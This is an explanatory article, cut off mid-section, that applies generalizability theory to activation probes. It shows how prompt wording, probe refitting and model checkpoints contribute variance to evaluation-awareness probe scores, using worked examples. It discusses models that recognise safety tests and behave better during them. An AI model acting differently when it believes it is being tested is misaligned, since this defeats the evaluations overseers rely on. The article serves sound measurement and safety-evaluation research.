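# Generalizability theory for activation probes: how much of a probe score comes from prompt wording, refitting and model version

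## What a probe score is and what generalizability theory adds

An activation probe is a simple function, usually linear, that turns a language model's internal activations into a score for some property. Researchers build probes for dispositions, which are tendencies to behave a certain way across situations, such as deceiving users, refusing requests or behaving differently when tested. They often report the score as a fact about the model. Generalizability theory is a branch of psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational testing. It estimates how much of the variation in a score comes from what is being measured and how much comes from conditions the tester could just as well have chosen differently.

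Psychometricians have applied the theory to assessments such as essay exams and clinical interviews since the 1960s. Few studies have applied it to activation probes. The fullest so far is Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, which concentrates on prompt wording and does not follow one model through successive versions.

### How researchers build and read a probe

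A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long vector of numbers, called its activations. A probe reads these vectors at one layer. Researchers usually want one reading per prompt, so they pool the readings from its tokens, commonly by averaging them all or using only the last token's reading.

Awareness of being evaluated is a convenient example, because several groups have probed for it. If a model can recognise a safety test and behave better during it, the test loses much of its value. A researcher first collects activations on prompts labelled "test" and on prompts labelled "deployment", meaning ordinary use. There are two usual ways to turn these activations into a probe.

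Logistic regression searches for a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* such that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) comes out near 1 when *x* is an activation from a test prompt and near 0 when it is from a deployment prompt. The weights depend on the training examples and on settings such as the penalty that keeps them small. A difference-of-means probe needs no search. The researcher averages the test activations, averages the deployment activations and subtracts:

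*w* = mean(*x* on test prompts) − mean(*x* on deployment prompts)

The result is a direction *w* in activation space, which researchers usually rescale to length one. They score a new prompt by computing *w·x*, the projection of its activation *x* onto *w*. A large value puts the prompt on the test side.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They used six datasets of paired entries and built one probe per layer from each, for a total of 480 probes. In one dataset, both entries in a pair ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and they differ only in whether the assistant answers yes or no. To read a probe, they projected each token's activation onto the probe direction, averaged over the tokens and compared the average with a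 threshold. They scored the probes on one subset of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of a model's knowledge about itself. Each prompt in that subset is labelled as test or deployment.

In a study like this, "probe score" can mean either of two numbers. One is the mean probe output, the average projection over a set of prompts. It depends on how large the activations at that layer are, which varies from model to model, so comparing a 3.1 for one model with a 2.4 for another is not very informative. The other is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, with 0.5 being chance. Suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two deployment prompts score 0.5 and 0.1. The test prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,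 a change of scale doesn't affect it, but it also can't be used to detect a shift that raises every prompt's score equally.

Nguyen and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on their six datasets. Each figure is for the best of 80 layers, which they chose by AUROC on the same data they used for scoring. This inflates all six figures to some degree.

Soon after, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) treated a score on prompts as a property of the model. They used one of the Nguyen team's datasets to build probes for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and scored each model by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. They reported that this score increases with model size as a power law, which would mean that larger models are more aware of being tested.

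### Three choices behind the number

Each of those 15 numbers depends on choices that do not appear in it. The most obvious is wording, since the 203 entries in the building data could have been phrased differently with the same intended meaning. The spread in AUROC across the Nguyen team's six datasets only hints at how much wording could matter, because the datasets also differ in subject and the selected layers range from 23 to 71. Chaudhary and colleagues ran a cleaner check on GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The default template gave a substantially higher peak than the other two. They suggest that the model's developers had specifically optimised that template, which may well be right, but the model's apparent awareness still varied with the markup.

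The next choice is the refit, one rebuild of the probe with a new training sample, split or random seed. A difference of means has no random starting point, so its direction varies only with the sample of prompts. Logistic regression also depends on the sample and, with some fitting algorithms, on the seed.

A probe score can also depend on the checkpoint, one saved version of a model's weights. Developers can update a model without changing its name. A researcher who wants to follow a disposition across updates can apply the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or build a new one for each version. If a frozen probe's score falls, the disposition may have weakened, or the new version may represent it along a different direction. If the researcher rebuilds the probe, the change in score also includes any effect of refitting.

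Prompt wording affects a probe score in two places. The building prompts supply the activations used to make *w*, so rephrasing them changes the probe and therefore its score on every item. The scoring prompts supply the activations *x* that the finished probe scores, and rephrasing one of them changes only the *x* for that prompt.

Published experiments vary the building prompts, the scoring prompts or both, and their results are not interchangeable. Noël rewrites the building prompts and holds 400 scoring items fixed. He warns the model in one evaluation framing that supervisors are watching the session live, and he describes an ordinary request to a production service in one deployment framing. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) instead keeps the probe that the Nguyen team released and rewrites the test prompts. It has a language model write seven deployment-style versions of each prompt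 with the same meaning. It then keeps the version that the probe scores as most like deployment, which works only because the score changes with phrasing.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) changes the wording of the scored prompts, then of the prompts used to build the probe. A standard probe classified 94.5% of deployment prompts as "evaluation" when they were recast in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Rebuilding the probe from pairs in which format no longer tracked context reduced the error to 7.2%. So a large effect of wording in the scored prompts can depend on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe.

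Most studies build a probe from one set of prompts and test it on another. For instance, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where each pair shares a task but differs in framing, and scores it on four datasets that contain none of those prompts. This guards against a high score that reflects only the training items, but 16 other equally reasonable pairs might still have given a different direction.

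### Why a retest cannot locate the disagreement

Psychology met the same difficulty long ago, and its first answer was classical test theory. The classical model writes an observed score as a true score plus error:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, describes the observed score *X* as one draw from a hypothetical distribution of the scores a person would get over repeated parallel forms of the test. The true score *T* is the mean of that distribution. Reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. Nobody observes *T*, but the correlation between people's scores on two parallel forms estimates this ratio.

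Suppose a laboratory scores ten models with an evaluation-awareness probe in spring and again in autumn. Between the two rounds, the laboratory rephrases the prompts used to build the probe and draws a new training sample, and the developers update several of the models. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.5. Classical test theory treats half the variance as error but doesn't separate the sources of that error. The rephrasing might account for nearly all of it, or the updates might. The laboratory needs to know which, because averaging over twenty refits would not reduce error caused by the wording.

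Changing one condition at a time helps less than one might expect, because a condition that stays fixed affects both scores in the same way and so is counted as part of the true score. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) shows how large this problem can be with real data from a Californian science assessment. Students worked through five practical tasks, and three raters marked every piece of work from 0 to 4. The analysis splits the variance of single marks into components. Stable differences between students contributed 0.298, and the tendency of different students to do well on different tasks contributed 0.493. The components involving the raters' own leanings were all close to zero, and the residual was 0.148.

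From these figures, two raters marking the same task should correlate at about 0.84 (0.791 divided by 0.939), which is high agreement. The same marks are much less reliable as a measure of a student's standing across all such tasks. For that purpose only the 0.298 counts as signal, so the ratio for one mark on one task is about 0.32 (0.298 divided by 0.939). Brennan recalls that investigators used to assume that once inter-rater agreement was high, no important reliability problem remained.

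Two refits of a probe from the same wording are like two raters marking the same task. They can agree almost perfectly even if a different wording would rank the models differently, and Noël's results roughly fit this pattern. A correlation also doesn't change when every model's score shifts by the same amount. If new wording adds 0.1 to every score, the retest correlation stays at 1, but a fixed threshold would flag more models.

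### Generalizability theory

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, proposed treating reliability as a question of how well one can generalise from an observation to the universe of observations it came from. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) extended the approach to scores with more than one source of error. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out the full theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Most researchers date the theory from that book, according to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, though the team had done most of the research in the 1960s. Many readers now learn the theory from later textbooks, including Shavelson and Webb (1991), *Generalizability Theory: A Primer*, and Brennan (2001), *Generalizability Theory*.

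Generalizability theory grew out of the complaint that a single error term is too coarse. An examiner chooses a test form, an occasion and a tester, and each choice can change the score. According to the 1991 primer, classical methods estimate one source of error at a time, while generalizability theory estimates several in a single analysis.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) introduces the vocabulary with the example of an investigator who wants to measure writing proficiency. Each candidate writes on several essay prompts, and several raters mark every essay. The candidates are the object of measurement, because the score is meant to show differences between them. Prompts and raters are facets, which are conditions of measurement that could have been different. The design is crossed because every candidate writes on the same prompts and is marked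 by the same raters. The investigator decides which other prompts and raters she would accept as substitutes for the ones she used, and another investigator may decide differently.

A candidate's universe score is the average the candidate would get across all those acceptable prompts and raters. Cronbach and colleagues described the ideal datum as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". In an earlier review, *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain that the theory avoids the phrase "true score" because a different choice of acceptable conditions gives a different universe, so a person has no single true score.

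A generalizability study, or G-study, collects crossed data and estimates a variance component for each factor and each interaction. In Brennan's invented figures, the variance components are 0.25 for candidates, 0.15 for the candidate-by-prompt interaction and 0.04 for the candidate-by-rater interaction. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these estimates to predict how other designs would perform. With one prompt and one rater, the generalizability coefficient, which measures how dependably the scores rank candidates, is about 0.45. Three prompts and two raters raise it to 0.74. The index of dependability, which also counts errors in the level of a score, is 0.68 for the same design. Extra prompts help more than extra raters here because candidates' standing varies more from prompt to prompt than from rater to rater.

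The terms carry over to probes as follows.

| Term | Essay marking | Activation probes |
|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Candidates | Models, or the scenarios that one model faces |
| Facets | Essay prompts, raters | Wordings, refits and, in some designs, checkpoints |
| Universe score | A candidate's average over all acceptable prompts and raters | A model's average probe score over all acceptable wordings and refits |
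| G-study | Every rater marks every candidate's essay on every prompt | The researcher scores every model under every wording and refit |
| D-study | How many prompts and raters to use | How many wordings and refits to average |

Generalizability theory fits probes well, with one complication. A probe is rather like a newly trained rater. The building prompts are like the sample scripts used in training, a refit is like a new trainee, and the scoring prompts are like the questions that candidates answer. In most essay studies, the raters are already trained, and how they learned to mark is not part of the design. A probe is trained within the experiment, so its training conditions should be included among the facets.

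Generalizability theory has been applied more to AI models' outputs than to their activations. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, explains G-studies and D-studies for benchmarks and lists prompt format among the causes of unstable rankings. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies a crossed design to models' measured preferences, with the measuring instrument as a facet. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that runs a model on a task) as random facets and finds a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for the safety scores of five models. With so few models, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879.

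Noël applies the method to activations. His main design crosses six evaluation framings with six deployment framings to make 36 wordings of the building prompts. Under each wording, he scores four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on four blocks of scoring items. He analyses the same kind of best-layer AUROC distance that Chaudhary and colleagues reported, and attributes 0.8% of its variance to the model. He fixes all random seeds and compares models of different sizes, not successive checkpoints of one model.

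Model checkpoints are hard to describe in the terms of generalizability theory. Shavelson and Webb point out that the theory assumes a steady state, in which a person's skill stays the same across occasions, so differences between occasions count as error. A student who takes a writing course between two essays breaks this assumption, and a higher mark on the second essay isn't necessarily error. A minor model update might reasonably count as another occasion. But safety training is meant to change how the model behaves, so treating the versions before and after it as interchangeable would count the effect of the training as error.

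## Deciding what is measured and which conditions vary

The same probe scores can be useless for one purpose and informative for another, so the first step in a generalizability study is to decide what the scores should distinguish. The invented AUROCs below are for two models, A and B, each probed at two checkpoints with the same two wordings of the building prompts.

| Model and checkpoint | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
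|---|---|---|
| A, spring | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A, autumn | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| B, spring | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| B, autumn | 0.64 | 0.74 |

### Four uses of one table

Suppose the researcher wants to rank the models. Averaged over each model's two checkpoints, the scores put A ahead of B under wording 1 (0.76 to 0.65) and behind B under wording 2 (0.66 to 0.75). Because the models are the object of measurement, the difference in how wording affects their scores counts as error, and this error is much larger than the 0.01 difference between their overall averages. The drop from spring to autumn also counts as error if the researcher wants a statement about A that holds for whichever version is running.

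Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the same choice for benchmarks on which one language model judges the answers of others. The judged systems are the object of measurement, so a judge's partiality towards particular systems is error. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) instead makes texts the object and has seven language models score every text in a collection. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, makes prompts the object. An interaction between model and prompt is error whether models or prompts are the object. A study that ranks models can reduce this error by averaging over more prompts, and one that ranks prompts can do so by averaging over more models.

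A researcher may instead want to rank scenarios within one model, for instance to find which of 200 situations the model represents most strongly as a test. The scenarios are then the object of measurement, wordings and refits are facets, and differences between models are irrelevant. A wording that lowers the probe output equally on every scenario does not change the ranking. The AUROCs in the table can't be used for this ranking, because each one describes a whole set of scoring prompts. The researcher needs the probe output for each scenario.

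The table is much more useful for detecting change between checkpoints. A's score fell by 0.08 under both wordings, and B's fell by 0.02 under both. The effect of wording 1 that is specific to A is present in both spring and autumn, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The remaining error comes from any wording that affects a model's two checkpoints differently. What the change includes depends on whether the researcher froze the probe or rebuilt it.

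Anand gives a formula for the smallest difference that a design can detect between two systems scored under the same conditions:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ)

Here σ²_δ is the error variance when only relative standing matters. The formula doesn't contain the variance between systems, which is hard to estimate from a few systems. In Anand's data, the bootstrap interval for the detectable difference was about ±7% of the estimate, while the interval for the between-system variance exceeded 100%. The same formula works for two checkpoints if σ²_δ includes only the interactions that involve checkpoint.

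Now suppose a laboratory has set a limit of 0.65 and wants to know whether the score of A's autumn checkpoint exceeds it. The score is above the limit under wording 1 but not under wording 2. Neither the generalizability coefficient nor the index of dependability is defined here, because both have the variance between objects in the numerator and there is only one object. A coefficient from a study of ten other models wouldn't help, since it could be high merely because those models differ widely. The laboratory needs a standard error for this one score. That error includes the effect of a wording that raises every model's score, even though such an effect wouldn't change a ranking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) takes this approach and puts a confidence interval around an average score.

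### Crossing models, wordings and refits

In the basic design for ranking models, the researcher builds a probe for every model from every wording with every refit. Ten models, eight wordings and five refits make 400 probes. Psychometricians write this design as *m* × *w* × *r* and split each score into an overall mean and seven effects:

*X* = μ + *m* + *w* + *r* + *mw* + *mr* + *wr* + *mwr,e*

The term *m* is the model's difference from the average model. The terms *w* and *r* are the shifts that a wording and a training sample, respectively, give to all models. The interaction *mw* is the further shift that a wording gives to a particular model, and *mr* is the further shift that a training sample gives to a particular model. The interaction *wr* is the further shift, across all models, from combining a particular wording with a particular training sample. The last term combines the three-way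 interaction with everything the design leaves out.

Separating the three-way interaction from noise requires a repeat within each cell. Anand had each judge score each answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because a cache had returned the stored first response, which made the noise appear to be zero. Scoring the same activations twice with a finished probe has the same flaw, because the arithmetic gives the same number each time. A new block of scoring items is a more informative repeat.

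Refits are crossed with models if every model uses the same training subsamples. The researcher might draw five subsamples of the building prompts once and fit five probes for each model from them. An unlucky subsample then tends to lower all the models' scores together, which leaves their ranking alone. If each model gets its own random subsamples, refits are nested within models, written *r*:*m*. The analysis then can't distinguish a generally poor subsample from one that suits a particular model badly. As Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, explains, a nested effect merges a main effect with an interaction:

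σ²_r:m = σ²_r + σ²_mr

If σ²_r is 0.002 and σ²_mr is 0.001, a single refit adds 0.001 to the error variance of a ranking in the crossed design and 0.003 in the nested one. Crossing takes no extra work, so it is usually the better choice.

Using the same seed numbers for every model doesn't guarantee that seeds are crossed with models. If the seed selects the training prompts, the same seed can give every model the same sample. But if it only sets the probe's starting weights, the weights from seed 42 for one model don't correspond to those from seed 42 for another model whose activation vectors have a different length.

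Refits can also be crossed with wordings if each wording wraps the same tasks. Noël keeps the task text byte-identical across framings, so the same subsample of tasks can be used under each one. The six datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used contain different entries, so a subsample of one has no counterpart in the others. With datasets like these, refits are nested within wordings but can still be crossed with models.

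Different wordings may share parts, as Noël's 36 pairs of framings do, since they combine two sets of six. If a model reacts oddly to one evaluation framing, the oddity affects all six pairs that contain it, so averaging over the 36 pairs reduces this error by a factor of 6, not 36. An analysis that wrongly treats the pairs as 36 separate draws gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, against 0.257 when the analysis treats the two sets as separate sources of error. By Noël's formula, the simpler analysis omits six sevenths of the error from models' reactions to each set.

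When model versions are added, checkpoints (*c*) are nested within lineages (*l*), because the second update of one lineage has no counterpart in another. The design becomes (*c*:*l*) × *w* × *r*. If every lineage passes through the same stages, such as before and after safety training, stage can instead be a factor crossed with lineage. The table gives the role of each main component when every checkpoint is tested with the same wordings.

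| Component | Ranking lineages | Change within one lineage | One checkpoint against a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Signal | Cancels | Part of the score |
| Checkpoint within lineage | Error | Signal | Part of the score |
| Wording | Cancels | Cancels | Error |
| Lineage × wording | Error | Cancels | Error |
| Checkpoint × wording, within lineage | Error | Error | Error |

Crossed refits follow the same pattern as wordings.

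### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a wider set, and fixed if the conclusions concern only those conditions. This choice changes the coefficient even when the data stay the same. In Brennan's essay example, the coefficient is 0.74 when the three prompts are treated as random. If the same three prompts will appear on every future form of the test, they are fixed, and a candidate's knack for them becomes part of what the test measures. Its variance then moves from error into universe-score variance, which raises the coefficient to 0.88.

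Fixing the wording is therefore an easy way to make a probe look dependable. A laboratory may fix the wording if it claims only that a model has a certain score with a certain wording. If it claims that one model is more aware of being tested than another, it should treat wording as random, because that claim is not limited to one wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly notes that each deployment of a judge uses one phrasing of the judging instructions and is subject to whatever variance comes with it. Noël compares a single-wording probe study to what the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973 called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which a researcher generalises from a sample of words while treating them statistically as the only words of interest.

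Some conditions have no natural population to sample from. Messing treats prompt variants as random but judge models as fixed, because researchers usually pick judges deliberately and don't want to generalise to all possible judges. Messing also fixes temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, regarding it as more like a dose than a sample. *Same Text, Different Numbers* treats its seven scoring models as draws from a broader population. Both choices are legitimate, but treating models as fixed limits the claims to those models, while treating them as random supports claims about the broader population. For probes, the layer and the pooling rule resemble temperature, because a researcher can choose them deliberately, report them and repeat the analysis with other settings.

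Refits are harder to classify. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, studied 24 automated essay scorers, combining six text encoders with four scoring methods, and trained them all with one seed. Gui argues that a deployed scorer is frozen, so randomness in its training is uncertainty about how developers produced it, not error in the scores it assigns. This is reasonable for a laboratory that fits one monitoring probe and cares only about its output, but it doesn't carry over to comparisons between models. Each model needs its own probe, and a lucky fit for one probe would look like a property of its model, so refits should be treated as random in these comparisons.

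The models in the study also represent a population, and changing that population can greatly change the coefficient. With seven models from three families, Noël obtained a coefficient of 0.00002 for comparing families on a single wording. Adding three SmolLM2 models raised it to 0.640. Noël declines to report 0.640 as a reliability because all three added models have fewer than two billion parameters, so much of the apparent difference between families could be a difference in size.

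### Which wordings belong to the population

Treating prompt wording as random assumes a population of wordings. The researcher has to define that population, as Brennan's investigator does for her essay raters. Researchers may reasonably define it differently, so readers need to know which definition a study used.

The wordings must at least concern the same thing. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task or rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode constant. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer does not meet this requirement, and Messing recommends treating it as a separate factor in the design.

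Noël's framings show how hard it is to vary wording without changing meaning. His evaluation framings include a trial under live human supervision, a red-team exercise and a leaderboard. A model might represent live supervision differently from a leaderboard because the situations differ, so some of the variance he assigns to wording may come from the situation. To the objection that his set is unusually diverse, he answers that two published correlations between probe score and model size, from groups that each chose their own wording, both fall within the range his wordings produce. That is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it doesn't establish that the framings mean the same thing. Noël also accepts that he designed the set and did not sample it from what researchers write, so the size of the wording component is specific to his design. A future study could separate wording from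 situation by writing several paraphrases of each situation and nesting paraphrases within situations.

Wordings by one author share habits of phrasing, and so do paraphrases from one language model. A defensible procedure would therefore give several writers the same written specification of the intended meaning and record who wrote each wording, so that the analysis can nest wordings within writers. Readers who don't know the intended label could then sort the wordings into test and deployment and flag any that add a new fact, such as a threat of punishment. The researcher would drop wordings on which the readers disagree.

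Style, length and format need to be controlled as well as meaning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the two prompts in each pair used to build the probe match in style, length and topic. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite prompts in benchmark format, and matches the lengths of the prompts it compares. A reasonable rule would exclude any wording whose test prompts are all multiple-choice and whose deployment prompts are all free-form, because a probe could learn to detect only the format.

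All exclusions should happen before anyone sees the probe scores. Prompts selected by their probe scores, like those in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, would be a poor sample for estimating wording variance.

### Choosing a score

Raw probe outputs have no common scale across models, and in a ranking of models the differences in scale can look like reliability. In essay marking, a rater who favours the top of the scale adds to the variance between raters. According to the textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, this harms the level of the scores but not the ranking. When the model is the object of measurement, however, differences in activation scale add to the variance between models, which counts as signal. A study of raw outputs could therefore report a coefficient near 1 that reflects little more than a stable ranking of activation sizes.

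Dividing each model's outputs by their standard deviation removes the difference in scale, but it can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A's outputs average 4 on test prompts and 2 on deployment prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Model B's average 1.2 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw gap is larger for A (2, against 0.4 for B), but the standardised gap is larger for B (2, against 1 for A). B's standardised gap may be larger because B represents the distinction more consistently, or because the scoring prompts happen to vary less for B in ways unrelated to testing. Subtracting each model's mean sets every model's average to zero, which removes the differences the study was meant to measure.

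Noël found that standardising a score can make it more dependable for the wrong reason. He compared each score with those of directions that carry no information about evaluation, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Across seven models, this raised the model's share of the variance from 4.6% to 23.8% and the generalizability coefficient from 0.123 to 0.484. But the average standardised scores of the four Qwen2.5 models were 0.85, 0.68, −0.36 and −0.28, so two of them scored below the uninformative directions' average. Noël calls the result "a stable property of the wrong thing", because part of the gain in dependability came from consistent differences in how far models fall short.

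AUROC avoids the scale problem, but it can't exceed 1, so the scores of strong probes bunch together near the top. If the outputs in both groups follow normal curves with equal spread, an increase from 0.60 to 0.64 means the group averages are about 0.15 standard deviations further apart, while an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 means they are about 0.96 standard deviations further apart. Two models with AUROCs near 1 can therefore look almost identical even when their probes separate the groups to very different degrees. Converting AUROCs to these distances before the analysis would spread out the high scores, but Noël points out that a mixture of multiple-choice and free-form prompts is unlikely to satisfy the equal-spread assumption.

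Noël and Chaudhary et al. analyse the distance of AUROC from 0.5, which also discards the sign. Probes with AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both score 0.2, although they order the prompts in opposite directions. Two wordings that produce such probes would therefore appear to agree, whereas AUROC minus 0.5 would show the disagreement.

### Hidden facets

A condition that a study never varies is a hidden facet. Brennan calls its consequences "the problem of one". If a study uses several refits but only one wording, its data contain no sign that other wordings exist. The usual calculation then estimates

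(σ²_m + σ²_mw) / (σ²_m + σ²_mw + σ²_mr/*n_r* + σ²_mwr/*n_r*)

where *n_r* is the number of refits. If wording is meant to be random, only σ²_m belongs in the numerator, so the coefficient is too high by whatever share σ²_mw takes up.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Brennan describes testing organisations that cite high correlations between raters from many separate analyses, each based on a single essay prompt. Each correlation is inflated in the same way, so their average is too. Ten laboratories that each found high agreement between refits, using only their own preferred wording, would have the same inflation in their results.

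Model versions are especially easy to overlook, because most comparisons use one checkpoint per lineage. The variance between models in such a study is σ²_l + σ²_c:l, and no analysis of those scores can separate the lineage variance from the variance between checkpoints within a lineage. The same problem affects interactions with wording, because a wording effect that is stable across a lineage can't be distinguished from one specific to the checkpoint tested. Testing a hundred lineages at one checkpoint each would estimate the sum of the two variances more precisely but still wouldn't separate them. A ranking of lineages based on such a study might largely reflect which version of each one the researcher tested.

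Sometimes the problem affects only part of a design. Noël's seven-model analysis nests models within families, but it includes only one Gemma model, so it can't estimate how models vary within that family. The other models receive the framing as a system instruction. Gemma doesn't accept a separate system instruction, so Noël had to put the framing in the user's message, and any difference between Gemma and the other families may come partly from that change.

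As a partial remedy, Brennan suggests running an auxiliary study that varies the hidden condition, even if it has fewer objects than the main study. For probes, a researcher who can score only one checkpoint for most lineages could score several from each of three or four, using the same wordings and training subsamples as the main study. This would give a rough estimate of σ²_c:l to subtract from the merged variance. The estimate would apply to the other lineages only if their developers make updates of a similar kind and size.

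## Estimating the variance components

The additive model for the crossed design splits each score into an overall mean and seven effects. The analysis treats each effect as a random draw that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the others, so the variance of a single score is the sum of seven variance components:

σ²(*X*) = σ²_m + σ²_w + σ²_r + σ²_mw + σ²_mr + σ²_wr + σ²_mwr,e

| Component | What a large value means |
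|---|---|
| σ²_m | Models differ in their average score over all wordings and refits |
| σ²_w | Some wordings raise or lower every model's score |
| σ²_r | Some training samples raise or lower every model's score |
| σ²_mw | Different wordings rank the models differently |
| σ²_mr | Different training samples rank the models differently |
| σ²_wr | Some pairings of wording and training sample raise or lower every model's score |
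| σ²_mwr,e | The three-way interaction is large, or something outside the design affects the scores |

σ²_mw matters most for comparisons between models. If it were zero, a change of wording would move all the models up or down together without changing their order. When it is large, the order can reverse, as it did for the invented models A and B. A wording can also add to σ²_mw by widening the gaps between models without reordering them, so it helps to check the rankings directly. Noël does this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings have little in common.

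### From mean squares to components

The oldest way to estimate the components starts from mean squares, which measure how much the averages for each effect vary. To calculate the mean square for models, the researcher averages each model's scores, squares each average's difference from the overall average and adds up the squares. She then multiplies the sum by the number of scores in each average and divides by the number of models minus one.

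For the model-by-wording mean square, she first averages over refits, which leaves one number for each model and wording. From each number she subtracts the model's average and the wording's average, then adds back the overall average. The remainder is the part that the separate effects of model and wording don't explain. She squares and sums these remainders, multiplies by the number of refits, *n_r*, and divides by (*n_m* − 1)(*n_w* − 1), where *n_m* and *n_w* are the numbers of models and wordings.

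The models' mean square does not estimate σ²_m directly, because a model's average over six wordings still contains its particular reactions to those six. On average, the variance between the models' averages equals

σ²_m + σ²_mw/*n_w* + σ²_mr/*n_r* + σ²_mwr,e/(*n_w* *n_r*)

The effects *w*, *r* and *wr* are absent because all the models share them in a crossed design. Multiplying this expression by *n_w* *n_r* gives the expected mean square for models. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab derives the expected mean squares for a design with one facet, and the same reasoning gives those for two:

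| Effect | Expected mean square |
|---|---|
| *m* | σ²_mwr,e + *n_r* σ²_mw + *n_w* σ²_mr + *n_w* *n_r* σ²_m |
| *w* | σ²_mwr,e + *n_r* σ²_mw + *n_m* σ²_wr + *n_m* *n_r* σ²_w |
| *r* | σ²_mwr,e + *n_w* σ²_mr + *n_m* σ²_wr + *n_m* *n_w* σ²_r |
| *mw* | σ²_mwr,e + *n_r* σ²_mw |
| *mr* | σ²_mwr,e + *n_w* σ²_mr |
| *wr* | σ²_mwr,e + *n_m* σ²_wr |
| Residual | σ²_mwr,e |

A component appears in a row of the table if its subscript contains every letter of that row's effect. Its multiplier is the number of scores that share one value of it. For example, σ²_mw has the multiplier *n_r* because *n_r* scores share each model-by-wording effect.

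To solve the equations, the researcher substitutes the observed mean squares for the expected ones and works up from the bottom row. In an invented example, she scores 8 models under 6 wordings with 5 refits, giving 240 scores. Each score is the distance, in standard deviations, between a model's average probe output on test prompts and its average on deployment prompts.

| Effect | Mean square | Calculation | Component |
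|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| *wr* | 0.28 | (0.28 − 0.12)/8 | 0.02 |
| *mr* | 0.36 | (0.36 − 0.12)/6 | 0.04 |
| *mw* | 1.62 | (1.62 − 0.12)/5 | 0.30 |
| *r* | 1.48 | (1.48 − 0.36 − 0.28 + 0.12)/48 | 0.02 |
| *w* | 5.78 | (5.78 − 1.62 − 0.28 + 0.12)/40 | 0.10 |
| *m* | 13.86 | (13.86 − 1.62 − 0.36 + 0.12)/30 | 0.40 |

In the last three rows, subtracting two interaction mean squares removes the residual twice, so the calculation adds it back once. The components happen to sum to 1.00, so each is also a share of the total variance.

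Simply taking the variance of the eight models' averages would give 0.462 (13.86 divided by 30). The extra 0.062 is error that averaging has not removed. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same bias in estimates of how widely models differ in ability, and corrects it by subtracting the average squared standard error.

The interaction of 0.30 is large enough to change the models' ranking substantially from one wording to another. Even if we averaged over enough refits to remove their effects, the models' scores under two wordings would correlate at only 0.57 (0.40 divided by 0.70). If the effects are normally distributed, about 31% of pairs of models would switch order between two wordings.

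*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* also solves mean-square equations for a design that crosses models with measuring instruments and outcomes. Its main result is a ratio that is close to 1 when the measurement reflects the pairing of a model with an instrument more than the model itself. In the invented probe study, the equivalent ratio is σ²_mw/(σ²_m + σ²_mw), or 0.43.

### The two coefficients

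The components become a statement about reliability once the researcher decides which of them count as error. For a ranking, only the interactions with the model do, each divided by the number of conditions that the score averages over:

σ²_δ = σ²_mw/*n_w* + σ²_mr/*n_r* + σ²_mwr,e/(*n_w* *n_r*)

The generalizability coefficient is then

Eρ² = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_δ)

The symbol stands for the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores, which this ratio approximates. Here *n_w* and *n_r* describe the design in which the score will be used, so they need not match the numbers in the study that supplied the components. For one wording and one refit, σ²_δ is 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.46, and

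Eρ² = 0.40/0.86 = 0.465

This value, 0.465, is also roughly the correlation to expect between two laboratories' scores if they scored the same models, each with its own wording and refit. If they used the same wording but different refits, wording would be a hidden facet and the expected correlation would rise to 0.81 (0.70 divided by 0.86).

When the level of the score matters, shifts that affect every model are errors too:

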